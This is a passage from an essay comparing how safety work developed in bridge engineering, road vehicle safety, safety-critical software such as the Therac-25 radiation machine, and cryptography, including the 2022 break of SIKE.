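A bridge designer starts by working out the loads, which include the weight of the bridge itself (the dead load), traffic and wind. The designer then calculates the force in each part and makes the part stronger than it should need to be. The safety factor measures this margin:

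safety factor = load that would break the part ÷ greatest load the designer expects

Suppose a steel hanger should never carry more than 20 tonnes and would break at 80. Its safety factor is 4. If the steel turns out to be a quarter weaker than the designer assumed, the hanger will break at 60 tonnes. If heavier traffic also raises the load to 30 tonnes, the factor falls to 2, but the hanger still holds.

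The margin can fail when the designer misjudges a load that another force normally cancels. For example, a pier's weight might hold one side down with a force of 20 tonnes while the expected wind lifts that side with a force of 10. The bolts at the base then carry no load, and multiplying that load by a safety factor of four still gives zero. If the wind pressure is four times higher than expected, the lifting force becomes 40 tonnes and the bolts have to hold 20.

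Codes set some of these figures, including minimum loads and margins, and American states license the engineers who take legal responsibility for a design. After a serious collapse, a public inquiry usually looks for the cause, and its findings can change the codes.

### Three collapses that changed practice

The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in December 1879 while a train was crossing it. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for a wind pressure of only 10 pounds per square foot, although he had used 30 for an earlier design to cross the Forth, according to *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*. French and American engineers were using 40 to 50 at the time. Bouch's calculations, described on Martin's page *Wind Theory*, wrongly showed that the wind would not pull on the bolts at the base of the columns and would put almost no force on the ties between them.

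The low wind allowance may not fully explain the collapse. According to the Open University, the engineer Benjamin Baker examined exposed structures near the bridge and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot. A sound bridge with a normal margin might have survived that pressure. The court of inquiry also found defects in the materials, and Lewis and Reynolds (2002) confirmed its conclusions in *Forensic engineering* after studying the surviving photographs and testimony.

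The members of the court disagreed about whether they should blame anyone. One of them, William Yolland, was the government's chief inspector of railways. Martin's *Court of Inquiry Findings* quotes an 1869 letter in which Bouch asked Yolland whether he needed to consider wind pressure at all for certain spans. The error therefore reflected uncertainty in the profession as well as Bouch's judgement.

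Bouch had also been designing a suspension bridge over the Forth. After the disaster, its promoters replaced his design with Baker's, and Parliament ordered government inspectors to check every stage of the work.

The Quebec Bridge in Canada collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. Pearson and Delatte (2006), in *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge*, explain that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had allowed unusually high stresses in the steel, which meant a smaller safety margin. He also failed to have the dead load recalculated after the project adopted a longer span, which reduced that margin further.

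In the two weeks before the collapse, the bend in one compressed member grew from 19 to 57 millimetres, according to Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse*. Cooper's on-site inspector believed the member had bent after installation, but Cooper and the contractor at first thought the bending was unrelated to the loads on the bridge. Cooper ordered work to stop on 29 August, and the bridge fell that evening.

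The next day, an official memorandum to the Government of Canada proposed that three engineers investigate under oath. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* reports that the engineers blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the contractor's designing engineer. Poor supervision seems to have contributed too, since the argument about the bending went on for two weeks. In the Engineers Ireland account, Sean Brady says the aftermath led to the American Institute of Steel Construction, which publishes standards for steel structures. The institute was not founded until 1921, so the collapse can only have been one of several influences.

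The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was the hardest of the three failures to foresee. It twisted apart in a fairly light wind on 7 November 1940, although its design fully met the accepted theory of the time, according to the state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. The bridge was light and very flexible, with a deck only 8 feet deep and a main span 72 times as long as the deck was wide.

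Wind passing the solid sides of the deck formed swirls that twisted the deck slightly. The twisting changed the airflow, which pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving, so each twist made the next one larger. Engineers call this torsional flutter. They could not find the danger by treating the wind as a steady sideways push, because the force depended on the bridge's own movement. Experts still disagree about some details.

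But wind had destroyed flexible suspension bridges before, most recently in 1889. Designers in the 1930s blamed those early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering, reviewed more than a century of such accidents and wrote that the old difficulties "had simply been forgotten".

This is perhaps the best argument that bridge building needed a separate safety discipline. Specialists whose job was to study failures might have preserved the lesson. It is less certain that anyone would have listened to them, because a few eminent designers set the profession's direction and favoured ever lighter bridges.

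Cheruku's *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (2018) notes that the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge led engineers to re-evaluate how they designed bridges. From 1942 to 1954, an advisory board studied how to protect suspension bridges from wind. *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes the board's members as leading suspension bridge engineers, so the designers themselves took charge of the problem. Designers now routinely test models in wind tunnels, and the Washington State Department of Transportation reports that the federal government requires these tests for bridges it helps to fund.

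These collapses are evidence that large-scale harm is not enough to produce a safety discipline. The Quebec collapse killed more than twice as many people as the Flixborough explosion, but bridge designers remained responsible for bridge safety. A collapsed bridge is an obvious failure, and engineers can usually examine the wreckage, find the cause and change the design rules. Tacoma Narrows shows that this can work even when designers did not foresee the failure.

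### Structural safety as a specialism

Some people nevertheless specialize in bridge safety. Researchers in structural safety estimate how likely a structure is to fail when its loads and strength are both uncertain. They have had a journal, *Structural Safety*, since the early 1980s. Forensic engineers investigate structures that have failed.

Forensic engineers clearly have methods and publications, but the other three signs of a separate discipline are weaker. Most learn the subject as part of structural engineering. The American Society of Civil Engineers has a forensic engineering division, but designers belong to the same society. Forensic engineers can be independent of a bridge's designers, but they usually start work only after something has gone wrong.

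Cheruku worked for an engineering firm, belonged to the society's forensic and wind engineering divisions, and served on a subcommittee for the American standard on design loads. His career is only one example, but it shows how much the work overlaps and is consistent with a specialism inside the parent field. Ordinary designers still do most of the work of keeping bridges safe, and some AI researchers would like their own field to work the same way.

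### Why drivers got the blame

Road deaths in the United States rose from 36 in 1900 to 47,089 in 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). In 1965, about 129 people died each day, more than four times the death toll at Flixborough. The yearly figures from 1900 to 1965 total 1,488,593 deaths.

The United States had a reactor safety committee by 1947, before it had any commercial reactors. Cars had killed hundreds of thousands of people by then, but usually only one or a few at a time. The growing total also hid a fall in the death rate, from about 24 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921 to 5.3 in 1965. The total rose because people were driving much more.

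Each crash also seemed to have an obvious culprit. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* summarises the historian Peter Norton's division of American traffic safety into four periods. Until the 1920s, people mostly held drivers responsible. From then until the 1960s, officials relied on the "Three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement, and concentrated on careless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads.

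Insurers did not challenge this view by inspecting the machine, as boiler insurers might have done. A 1933 Travelers Insurance Company publication blamed road deaths on individuals, according to Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015). President Truman's 1946 highway safety conference focused on public support, state traffic laws, driver licensing and education, according to the FHWA.

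Drivers were often at fault. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) cite evidence that, among drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused, between half and three-quarters had been drinking. But they objected to treating a collision as one person's fault when a change to the car or the road could have prevented it. If a driver fails to see another car at a junction, people tend to blame the driver, even if a building blocked the view.

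Investigators seldom checked for faulty brakes, tyres or steering, so accident statistics rarely listed them as causes, which made driver error look even more important. William Haddon, a doctor and one of the paper's two authors, later accused manufacturers of emphasising individual responsibility to avoid building safer cars. He was not a neutral observer, because when he wrote this in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* he was president of an insurers' research institute and favoured requiring automatic crash protection.

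### How a fall led to safer cars

The challenge to this view came mainly from outside the car industry. Hugh DeHaven had survived a mid-air collision while training as a pilot in the First World War, and wondered why he had lived when others died in milder crashes. In 1942 he published a study of eight people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that survival depended on how the body stopped as well as how fast it was moving.

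Ignoring air resistance, the average force during the stop is easy to estimate:

average deceleration, in multiples of gravity = height of fall ÷ stopping distance

A person who falls 50 feet, or 600 inches, lands at about 39 miles per hour. Stopping within one inch means an average deceleration of 600 times gravity. If the ground or an object gives way by six inches, the average falls to 100 times gravity. Spreading the force over more of the body also reduces injury. A padded dashboard can therefore save someone who would die hitting a hard, sharp edge at the same speed.

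DeHaven pursued his work at Cornell's medical college, which set up a project on aircraft crash injuries in 1942 and another on car crashes in 1953. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, strengthened the case by testing a restraint on himself. He slowed from 632 miles per hour to a stop in 1.4 seconds, an average deceleration of about 21 times gravity, without permanent injury.

Haddon applied methods from public health to car safety. Epidemiologists distinguish the agent of a disease, such as the malaria parasite, from its carrier, such as the mosquito. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson pointed out that energy is the agent in injuries, and Haddon reached the same conclusion independently a few months later. On this view, a car carries mechanical energy much as a mosquito carries malaria, and engineers can reduce injuries by controlling how the energy reaches the body.

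### Before, during and after the crash

Haddon (1968) divided an accident into three phases in *The Precrash, Crash, and Postcrash Parts of the Highway Safety Program*. Factors in the first phase make a crash more likely, those in the second determine how badly it injures people, and those in the third affect whether the injured survive and recover. He also developed a table, now called the Haddon matrix, that combines the phases with the people, vehicle and surroundings involved.

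If a drunk driver misses a bend at night and hits a pole, a police report might give drunkenness as the only cause. Haddon's method reveals many more ways to reduce the harm.

| Phase | Person | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The driver is drunk (police checks) | The brakes are worn (regular inspection) | Nothing marks the bend (a warning sign) |
| During | The driver has no belt on (a law on wearing belts) | The steering column hits the driver's chest (a column that absorbs energy) | The pole is rigid (a pole that breaks away) |
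| After | The driver is bleeding (first aid from passers-by) | Fuel leaks and may catch fire (a stronger tank) | Help arrives late (a better ambulance service) |

The most important cause of a crash need not be the best place to intervene. A roadside pole that breaks away when hit protects a drunk driver, a tired driver and a driver whose tyre has burst. Haddon warned that his matrix only helps people find possible measures, and that they still have to compare the costs and benefits.

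Haddon preferred what he called passive measures, which protect people without any effort on their part. Evidence on seat belts supported this preference. Baker and Haddon describe a television campaign, tested on one of two cable networks in the same community, that did not increase belt use. About half the drivers wore belts in 1974 cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened them, compared with a quarter in other cars.

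Passive measures can also do harm. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) examines the mid-1990s controversy over accusations that airbags, which inflate automatically in a crash, had killed dozens of people.

### Ralph Nader and the 1966 laws

Ralph Nader read DeHaven's study of falls as a law student. His 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* popularised the view that faulty vehicles, not just faulty drivers, were to blame for accidents. Transportation History's *1966* (2022) credits him with doing more than most people to bring about the federal laws that followed.

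In the original roll calls, the Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act 76–0 and the House passed it 371–0, according to the University of Delaware Library. A companion law, the Highway Safety Act, supported state programmes such as driver education and vehicle inspection. President Johnson signed both on 9 September 1966. In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety* (1966), he compared the 614 Americans killed on the roads over the Labor Day weekend with the 29 servicemen killed in Vietnam over the same days. Johnson nominated Haddon to run the new federal safety agency.

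The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risk both of accidents and of injury "in the event accidents do occur". The second half of the definition made DeHaven's idea law. The Act required the government to issue its first standards by the end of January 1967 and revised ones a year later, and to research and collect data on how vehicle design affected crashes and injuries. Haddon's *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* lists early standards for safety belts, windshields, door locks and energy-absorbing steering assemblies.

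By then crash-injury research had already existed for more than twenty years, and Nader's book and the laws gave it public attention, money and official posts. A 1968 commission on traffic safety said the research was still about where medicine had been fifty years earlier, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Findings and Conclusions*. Formal training developed more slowly, and in 1980 Haddon reported that only a few major universities offered courses on injury control.

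Vehicle safety shows that a safety discipline can form around a technology that is not autonomous and whose failures are individually small and fairly easy to explain. The field formed without a single famous disaster. The huge yearly death toll gave researchers plenty of evidence, but they could use that evidence only after they stopped treating each crash mainly as a driver's mistake.

The number of lives saved by the 1966 laws is hard to estimate from national figures. Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles fell 53 per cent between 1965 and 1985, from 5.3 to 2.5, but they had fallen 51 per cent in the previous twenty years, from 10.7 in 1945. The laws may have kept the long-term decline going after the rate rose in the early 1960s, though roads, emergency care and driving habits were changing too.

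## Software

Software is a strong candidate for a safety discipline because people use it almost everywhere and cannot reliably predict what a large program will do, although it has never killed people on the scale that cars have. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), the computer scientist Tony Hoare cited crude estimates that professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a million-line program would contain 1,000 to 10,000 errors, any one of which could in principle disrupt the whole system.

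Testing finds only some of these errors. If a steel girder holds 80 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will also hold 79, but a program can handle the values 79 and 81 correctly and still fail at 80. Its behaviour may also depend on the order and timing of a user's actions, so there are too many combinations to test them all.

Most software failures result in lost time or money. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) reports that most computer failures in industry injure nobody and become public only when they are of general interest. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because the harm an error can do depends on what the program controls.

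### The machine without interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer. Its maker, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed 11 in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

Doctors aimed the machine's electron beam directly at shallow tumours. For deeper ones, the machine fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that turned it into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in place.

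The Therac-20, an earlier model, had interlocks that worked independently of the computer to keep the machine from running in a dangerous state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, and it included routines from older machines.

In 1983 AECL used a fault tree to analyse the hazards of its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. It apparently left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. But an error in the original program can stay harmless for years until a user happens to trigger it. AECL also put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

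### How the overdoses happened

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, triggered such an error by correcting a typing mistake quickly:

1. She typed "x" for X-rays, and the program began setting the magnets that control the beam. This took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
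3. One part of the program moved the turntable to match her correction. Another part, which set the beam, checked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds. It missed the correction and left the beam at X-ray strength.
4. The screen showed that the machine was ready, and she turned on the beam.

The dose overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the screen showed 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. It also displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. Operators were used to such messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 on some days. She pressed a key to continue. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom did not work, so she could not tell that the patient was already getting up for help when the beam hit him again. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180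 his doctor had prescribed.

This was the fourth of six known accidents.

| Date and place | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital that the suspected fault was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Suffered severe hip damage, then died of cancer | Blamed a switch, though it could not reproduce the fault |
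| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Needed surgery and had a minor disability | Said the machine could not have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Became paralysed and died after five months | Found no fault and suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Died after three weeks | Reproduced the error once the hospital had explained how |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Died in April from complications related to the overdose | Found a different software error |

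Accounts of the toll differ. Leveson's 1992 essay on boilers and software gives seven accidents and four deaths, but the fuller investigation she published with Turner a year later documents six accidents and links three deaths to overdoses. Fleischman also counts three deaths. The link to an overdose is least clear for the third death, because the last Yakima patient already had terminal cancer.

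### Why the response took so long

After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the turntable switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at Yakima later said this claim was one reason they had not suspected an overdose in December 1985, which delayed the discovery of the hazard.

In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the Therac-25 shut down fully after a dose fault, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing one key. AECL only reduced the number of times they could do so from five to three. It also told hospitals that it knew of no similar injuries, so each had to investigate alone.

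After the second accident at Tyler, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type fast. The fault had been very hard to predict, but it was not opaque, since engineers could trace it to particular lines of code once they knew how to repeat it.

AECL then wrote to hospitals, advising them to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and declared the machine defective in May 1986. Hospitals kept using it while AECL and the FDA argued over the details of a permanent repair. American and Canadian regulators did not advise against routine treatment with it until February 1987, after the last overdose.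 An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes planned after the Tyler overdoses would have prevented that one, but the company had not installed them by then.

The Therac-20 contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and traced this to the unusual ways they edited their entries. The machine's interlocks stopped the beam, so the error was only a nuisance.

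### Software and steam boilers

Leveson's 1992 essay, which IEEE PSES reprinted, argued that software engineers were repeating the history of high-pressure steam. Computer hardware had improved much faster than people's ability to write dependable programs, just as engines had improved faster than boilers. Engineers were again adding safety features before they understood the causes of failure, and operators were again getting the blame. She cited an Air Force study of 681 in-flight emergencies in which crews recovered from equipment and maintenance problems 659 times and made only 10 errors.

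Her best evidence that designers could do better came from two nuclear power stations. Both used computers to shut down a reactor in an emergency, but the programs were very different:

| | Ontario Hydro, Canada | Sizewell B, England |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Design | Simple code, with hardware devices as a safeguard against some software errors | 300 to 400 microprocessors, with control and shutdown functions in one system |
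| Checking | Mathematical checks and safety analysis as well as tests | Too large for the most sophisticated checks, in Leveson's view |

Canadian regulators had licensed the Ontario system, while the British one was still under review. Leveson objected that Sizewell B also broke the established design rule that the equipment that shuts a reactor down must be independent of the equipment that runs it. The comparison shows that much of the complexity was a choice. It concerns how thoroughly engineers could check each design and does not measure how often either would fail.

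She did not want to keep computers out of dangerous systems. Her model was Elihu Thomson, an inventor who in the 1880s thought high-voltage electricity too dangerous but promoted safety devices for it instead of campaigning for a ban.

The analogy with boilers is weaker for inspection, because a program does not corrode. A yearly inspection would add little unless someone had changed the code or put it to a new use.

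### Why separately written programs share faults

Leveson gave N-version programming as one example of a misconceived safety feature. In this method, several teams each write a program for the same task, and the computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority answer. According to her essay, most computerised airliners of the time used some form of it.

The idea of having separate teams write versions of the same program came from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a part in case one wears out. But software errors are design mistakes, and separate teams can make the same ones. They may all work from the same incomplete specification, or find the same part of the problem difficult.

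Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about 1 input in 333,000. But suppose all the failures occur on the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time. Each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall (1/100 × 1/10), but the chance that at least two fail on a hard input is 2.8 per cent, so the vote gives the wrong result on about 1 input in 3,600. Three versions are then less than four times as reliable as one, whereas they would be more than 300 times as reliable if the failures were independent.

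Separately written versions of a program can fail together, just as two reactor pumps can fail because of the same maintenance mistake. Leveson pointed to a mathematical analysis and a series of experiments, including one she had worked on, that cast doubt on the assumption that such versions fail independently. Extra versions may still be useful, but these findings undermine claims of extremely high reliability that are based on multiplying the versions' failure rates together.

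### Hoare's question

Many computer scientists had expected errors to limit the size of programs unless programmers could prove mathematically that their code was correct. By 1996 telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and received thousands of updates a year, though hardly anyone was writing such proofs. Hoare, who had pioneered these proofs and had little reason to play down their importance, asked why the prediction had been wrong.

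Hoare answered that programmers had adopted the methods of other engineers. They reviewed designs, tested rigorously, corrected errors that customers found and built in generous margins, such as repeated checks for conditions that should never occur. Research on proof had contributed indirectly by shaping programming languages and habits. In *Software quality*, Cook (2018) thought Hoare's question still stood two decades later, when systems had become far larger.

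Hoare also suggested that most remaining errors hardly matter, because people use a program in much the same way every day. If programmers find 100 new errors a year, and each would appear only once in 5,000 years, the program must contain about 500,000 such errors (100 × 5,000). Even if they corrected every error they found, they would need 1,000 years to remove a fifth of the total.

That is reassuring only if a rare error does little damage. In telephone exchanges, routines that reset suspicious records could lengthen the time between crashes from hours to months, and nobody noticed the occasional loss of data. Hoare said this would hardly be suitable for air traffic control. Leveson (1995) points out in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 was very reliable in the ordinary sense, since its software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL had taken that record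 as evidence of safety.

### Counting the deaths

Hoare supported his case with the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's survey of computer-related deaths. In Hoare's account, several thousand people had died in accidents that investigators could reliably attribute to dependence on computers, but software errors explained "only ten or so" of the deaths, mostly from radiation treatment. The software figure looks too low. *Software Horror Stories*, an online list of failures, links 28 deaths to a flaw in the Patriot missile defence system.

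Even so, software errors would account for only a small share of the total. According to a summary by the blogger yabrielus (2018), MacKenzie concluded in his 1994 article that faulty design alone seldom caused a death. Much of the article is about how people and computers work together in hospitals, aircraft, factories and the armed forces. MacKenzie therefore wanted psychologists and organisational specialists to work on computer safety alongside programmers.

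Low counts may also reflect poor reporting. Leveson and Turner cite government auditors who found that the FDA heard of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. The agency did not learn of the Marietta overdose until after the accidents in Tyler.

A deeper problem is that a low death toll can result from caution. MacKenzie suggested that computers may become safer if people believe they are dangerous, and dangerous if people trust them. Leveson likewise attributed the small number of accidents before 1992 to restraint in letting computers control hazardous equipment. The Therac-25 fits this explanation well, because AECL removed protection that had worked. But it is only one machine, and Hoare's example of telephone exchanges shows that ordinary engineering can also make very large programs dependable.

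### Separate rules for separate industries

Most software safety specialists work within the industry whose equipment the software controls, partly because preventing accidents requires someone who understands that equipment, such as an aircraft or a reactor. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents they knew of came from flawed requirements, such as a specification that overlooked a possible state of the equipment. A program can meet such a specification and still cause an accident, and a mathematical proof of the code would not reveal the omission.

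Industries have their own software standards, including DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 62304 for medical devices, EN 50716 for railways and IEC 60880 for nuclear power. The aviation standard divides software into five levels by how serious its failure would be. A broader standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems in many industries, but it too applies only where a failure could cause harm.

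Leveson was still dissatisfied with such standards in 2017 because she thought nearly all of them focused on whether code met its requirements and did too little to find out whether those requirements were safe. She also objected to estimating the probability of software errors, and preferred the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and had lost none certified under it since. This record covers whole submarines, so it cannot show how well the approach works for software.

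The aviation industry can now respond to a software hazard much faster than AECL did. In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. About four weeks after the incident, regulators ordered airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before returning them to normal service. Most needed only an earlier version of the software.

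The specialists share some methods and meetings across industries. Ontario Hydro's engineers, for example, applied fault trees to their shutdown program. Leveson's *My 36 Years in System Safety Engineering* (2017), presented at the 25th Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, covers a career that began around 1981, four years before the first Therac-25 overdose. The overdoses gave software safety its best-known case, but people trained in system safety were already working on such problems.

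General software has much less of this. In 1992 many American government standards required a licensed engineer in certain posts on critical projects, but Leveson found no similar rule for the software engineers working beside them. In 2018 members of a system safety mailing list were still discussing whether software needed an equivalent of fire codes (Tockey 2018, in *A Fire Code for Software?*). One difficulty is that fire threatens most buildings in much the same way, whereas a program that lays out newspaper pages and one that shuts down a reactor share no comparable hazard.

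## Cryptography

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Because that is its only purpose, a cipher is worthless once an enemy can read the messages, whereas a program that lays out newspaper pages can be useful even with a thousand errors. Cryptographers already work to keep enemies from reading the messages, so a separate group of cipher safety specialists would have nothing left to do.

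Although one could call cryptography a safety discipline because it has its own journals, conferences and university chairs, it prevents harm by eavesdroppers and forgers, whereas process safety prevents harm from chemical plants themselves. The people who design ciphers also work to keep them from failing, much as bridge designers do with bridges.

Unlike a failed bridge, a broken cipher still seems to work perfectly. The German armed forces relied on Enigma machines throughout the Second World War while Allied codebreakers read much of the traffic. Cryptographers therefore have to look for failures rather than wait for them to become apparent.

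### Attacks and proofs

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than it can replace the system. If a cipher has to be secure even when the enemy knows its design, its designers lose little by publishing it, and they gain the help of everyone who tries to break it. Other cryptographers have a reason to try, because they make their reputations partly by breaking one another's designs.

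If an encryption scheme has survived attacks, that shows only that nobody has broken it yet. Since the late 1970s cryptographers have added a second kind of evidence, a proof that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme is a simple example. A user publishes a number, such as 77, and keeps its prime factors, 7 and 11, secret. (Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long.) To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by 77 and sends the remainder.

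Suppose somebody had a method for working backwards from the remainder. They could use it to find the secret factors:

1. Choose a number, such as 9. Its square is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.
2. Give the method the 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder (2, 9, 68 and 75), and the method cannot tell which one was the starting point. Suppose it returns 2.
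3. Subtract and add: 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11.

An answer of 75 also leads to the factors after a little more arithmetic. Answers of 9 and 68 do not help, but trying other starting numbers soon gives an answer that does. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring, which mathematicians have worked on for centuries.

Such a proof covers only the kind of attacker it describes. Rabin's proof assumes that the attacker works alone. An attacker who could persuade the key's owner to decrypt chosen numbers would have the owner doing step 2 for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now expects general-purpose schemes to resist attackers who have this kind of help, according to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025). In that round, NIST required designers to summarize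 the known attacks and encouraged them to supply proofs, though proofs were optional.

The proof also depends on the hard problem being hard, and nobody has proved that factoring is. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, "shaky". Cryptographers have known since 1994 that factoring might not stay hard, because that year the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could factor huge numbers.

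### Replacing ciphers before they fail

No quantum computer could break widely used public-key cryptography when NIST held its first workshop on the problem in April 2015. NIST invited designs for quantum-safe replacements in December 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

Cryptographers started early because spies can record encrypted messages and keep them until they have a machine that can read them. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how much time this takes away. Trouble follows if

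years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the machine exists

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 15 years, a hospital needs 10 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 20 years away. Records the hospital sends just before the switch must stay secret until year 25 but will be readable from year 20, and no later repair can protect them. To avoid this, the hospital should have started changing its systems five years ago.

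No disaster prompted this early start. It was a response to a forecast, like the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research.

### How SIKE failed

SIKE was a candidate to replace the methods two computers use to agree on a secret key over a public line. Its security relied on a branch of geometry quite different from the mathematics behind the other candidates. NIST valued that variety because it did not want a single mathematical breakthrough to rule out every usable standard. On 5 July 2022, NIST chose another scheme, Kyber, as its first standard for this purpose and kept SIKE and three others for further study.

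By 30 July a member of NIST's public forum had shared a paper in which two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE. The forum post, Doge Protocol's *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), quoted a running time of about 62 minutes on one processor core for the version with the lowest security level. Breaking that version was supposed to take about as much work as trying 2¹²⁸ possible keys. The final version of the paper, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), reported a time of about ten minutes.

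SIKE's security proof was correct, but it assumed that a certain problem was hard, and the problem turned out to be easy. Two computers using SIKE had to publish extra information about their secrets to make their calculations match, and Castryck and Decru found that a theorem from 1997 could be used to work out the secrets from this information. Earlier attacks had broken variants of the underlying scheme with unusual settings, but not SIKE itself. *MCSI* (2026) points out that a related design that publishes no such information was unaffected.

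The researchers supplied their code, so anyone who doubted the result could run the attack. SIKE's designers accepted the result, and in their entry on NIST's *Round 4 Submissions* page they now warn people not to use SIKE. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC, one of the three remaining candidates, as a second standard alongside Kyber.

The people involved also show how little cryptography separates design from safety work. Castryck had helped design the related scheme that survived. In their paper, he and Decru thank Craig Costello and Luca De Feo, who were both on the SIKE team, for helpful discussions.

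Dustin Moody, who worked on the selection at NIST, thought the episode showed that the evaluation process was working, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody*. The break did come before SIKE became a standard, but he also said that his team had seen no signs of weakness in SIKE beforehand. Castryck and Decru's 2023 slides date the underlying scheme to 2011, so it had survived for 11 years. A long record of failed attacks is evidence of security, but nobody can say how many years are enough to trust a scheme.

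When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they allowed for the possibility that it was flawed by combining it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. A reactor with two pumps of different designs is protected in the same way.

Retiring a scheme already in wide use is much harder. In 2004 the mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed that MD5, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a file, was broken. Eight years later, investigators found that spyware called Flame had exploited MD5 to pass as Microsoft software.

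Cryptography fits the idea that a field absorbs safety work when its whole purpose is to prevent failure, but another explanation also fits. Breaking a candidate cipher hurts nobody, so cryptographers can learn by trial and error before people rely on it, which missile engineers could not do with their systems.

### Harm from ciphers that work

A cipher can also do harm when it works. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that university research would help other governments encrypt their messages better. It also worried that published attacks would expose weaknesses in codes still in use.

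The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group on the problem in 1980. In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which researchers would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a passage, but they could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought restraints would weaken the open research needed to protect private data.

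The review gradually fell out of use while open research flourished. This is consistent with Davida's argument, but it does not show what the NSA lost, because the agency does not disclose which messages it failed to read.

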